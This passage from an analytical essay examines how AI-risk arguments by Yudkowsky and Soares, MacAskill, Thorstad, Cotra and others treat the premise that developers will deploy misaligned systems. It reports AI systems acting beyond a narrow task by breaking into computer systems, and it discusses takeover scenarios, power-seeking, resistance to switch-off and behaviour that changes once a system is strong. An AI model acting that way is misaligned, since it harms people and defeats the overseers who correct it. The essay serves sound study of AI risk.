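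They propose "accident leveraging", which means preparing to use an AI accident to win support for a ban, without causing one. In replies to their critics, they consider Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred's suggestion that mass unemployment caused by AI could serve the same purpose. They know of no good example of unrest over jobs leading to a permanent ban on automation. The Luddites failed to stop textile machines in England, although New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. Unrest in Europe would also do little to change policy in the United States or China. The biggest problem for the proposal is that AI becomes harder to remove as more businesses use it, so each release of a harmless system can make it harder to refuse a dangerous one later.

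Another critic, the philosopher Leonard Dung, pointed out that humanity might survive because well-aligned AI systems restrain the others. Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a fifth possibility and illustrate it with a simple model in which each advanced system has a 60% chance of being aligned. If there is only one system, humanity has a 60% chance of surviving. If there are thousands and they bargain instead of fighting, about 60% of them are aligned, so humanity survives with about 60% of the resources.

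In that model, people deploy thousands of misaligned systems and survive, so the deployment premise would be true but catastrophe would not follow. LeCun had hoped for something similar when he proposed using machines to police other machines. But Cappelen and colleagues note that the systems might fight, that a misaligned minority might easily destroy humanity anyway, and that alignment might make the aligned systems less capable.

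### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is also its main claim. *IABIED Book Review* quotes the full version, which is that if any company or group anywhere builds an artificial superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. This leaves open whether anyone will build one, and Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to make sure nobody does.

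Their demand for a ban makes sense only if companies would otherwise go ahead. By 2025 this needed little argument, because leading companies said openly that they were trying to build such systems. Carlsmith had given the incentive premise 80% as a forecast, but by then it came close to describing the existing situation. The companies would not agree that they were going to build an unsafe system, but the book addresses this in its conditional claim, which says that nobody yet knows how to build a safe one.

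According to a review published by Lawfare, the book does not conclusively settle what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the effective altruism movement, similarly argued that the book skips the crucial period between roughly human-level AI and a far stronger superintelligence. He suggested that during that period people could first align or control a system slightly below human level, then use its help with the next, more capable one, and so on. He has put the risk of an AI catastrophe at between 1% and 10%.

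MacAskill's alternative depends on a long series of good decisions about deployment, because at each stage somebody has to judge whether the current system is trustworthy enough to help with the next. He also thought a ban was very unlikely and could backfire, since it would give the laggards time to catch up with the leaders and leave more competitors if development resumed. In 2022, Yudkowsky had cited much the same point about the spread of AI as a reason for despair.

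One of Soares's colleagues answered MacAskill by comparing gradual AI progress to a ruler giving a general one new soldier a day. The ruler might feel safe because the army grows slowly, but one day the general will be able to stage a successful coup. Tests done while the general was too weak to try may not reveal what the general will do once strong enough. The colleague added that the book's story of disaster doesn't need a sudden jump in capability, since its AI gets stuck at around human level.

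The comparison is a good answer to the view that slow progress is enough for safety. But the ruler decides every morning whether to hand over another soldier, and the story doesn't explain why the ruler never stops. Competition with a neighbouring ruler who is also enlarging an army would explain it, but that is the incentive premise again.

Some people who share the book's worries leave these decisions out on purpose. In the comments under *The Problem*, a statement of the case on LessWrong, one commenter estimated that three years with nearly human-level AI would make a takeover look three times less likely, but would also make the question much more complicated. An opposing view in the same discussion was that nobody can model the years before superintelligence with much confidence, so it may be more useful to work towards a pause. The difficulty of modelling those years is a fair reason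 not to put a precise number on the deployment premise, but the argument should still include it, because uncertainty about what developers will do makes the conclusion uncertain too.

### Thorstad's choice of target

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out and names all six of Carlsmith's premises, including "Incentives". He then mentions several ways to resist the argument: the technology may not arrive in time, people might lose power in some milder sense, or a future without humanity might not be a catastrophe. He doesn't mention disputing Incentives. He has not necessarily come to accept that premise, which he gave only 20% when he reviewed Carlsmith's report, but he thinks another part of the argument is weaker.

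He criticizes the argument from instrumental convergence. He observes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, a proof that power is useful to an AI does not show that the AI would disempower all of humanity to get it.

Thorstad states a premise called "Misaligned Deployment", that humanity will soon develop and deploy a wide range of misaligned agents. None of the other works states the deployment premise as plainly. He would not be surprised if it were true in a weak sense, in which an AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. But the argument for catastrophe depends on agents that care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that they would accept it, and he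 sees no good reason to expect those.

Thorstad's evidence is about training. Russell had imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer quickly and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do the same if it were a superintelligence with that sole aim, and it said it would not, on moral grounds. This shows that the model can identify the right answer, but a model that does so in conversation can still act differently in the middle of a task. The Claude models that broke into real computer systems while pursuing a narrow task did something like this. Still, those incidents were very far from an attempt to disempower humanity, and Thorstad is right to ask for evidence of how far such behaviour would go.

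Thorstad also attacks a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who showed that for most possible goals an agent does better to keep its options open, and being switched off leaves it with only one. In a simplified version, an agent can reach three outcomes if it stays on and one if it doesn't. If its goals are random, its favourite outcome is one of the first three 75% of the time. Thorstad proposes replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. If Dreamland has thirty states, the agent's favourite is there 30 times out of 33 (91%). So either developers have an easy way to make most agents harmless, or we can learn little about real agents by counting possible goals.

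Most readers will choose the second conclusion, and Thorstad has considerable sympathy for it. In explaining why the first would matter, he says that the risk can be avoided if the threat is easy to fix. That is true, but someone would still have to fix it, and manufacturers do not always make easy repairs, as the long delay in installing seat belts shows.

### Is it about speed?

Authors who expect a sudden jump in AI capability can treat building the system as the decisive act, but those who expect gradual progress have to explain why developers keep releasing systems they could have held back. The later works only partly fit this pattern.

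| Work | Pace of progress | Decision to build or release |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Sudden in the story, slower in her own forecast | Stated assumption |
| *AGI Ruin* | Possibly too fast for people to react | Premise that somebody will build it |
| Karnofsky | Left open | Starting point for advice to developers |
| Grace | Rapid or gradual | Missing from the outline |
| Bales and colleagues | Rapid rise possible but not required | Separate question |
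| Swoboda and colleagues | Rapid self-improvement | Most promising point at which to stop |
| Cappelen and colleagues | Any, over thousands of years | Covered only by a general ban |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Any | Condition in the main claim |
| Thorstad | Left open | Named premise, disputed only in its strong form |

*AGI Ruin* and the papers by Bales and colleagues and by Swoboda and colleagues fit the pattern best. Grace does not fit, because she allows for AI that gains control gradually but doesn't explain why people would let it. Yudkowsky and Soares are also an exception. They tell a story without a jump but still treat building the system as the fatal step, because they think its behaviour while it is weak is poor evidence of what it will do when it is strong. A jump is one reason to believe that developers get only one try, and deceptive or unpredictable systems are another. An author's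 view of whether developers can correct mistakes therefore explains how they treat deployment better than speed alone does.

Cotra is a different kind of exception, because she separated the laboratory from deployment to make her story simple but did not expect the separation to last. She thought companies would more likely train their models continuously over many years, largely on experience from real use, with no clear line between deploying one model and training the next. Developers would then face a long series of small decisions to continue, and it would be hard to say which of them was the decision to deploy a dangerous system.
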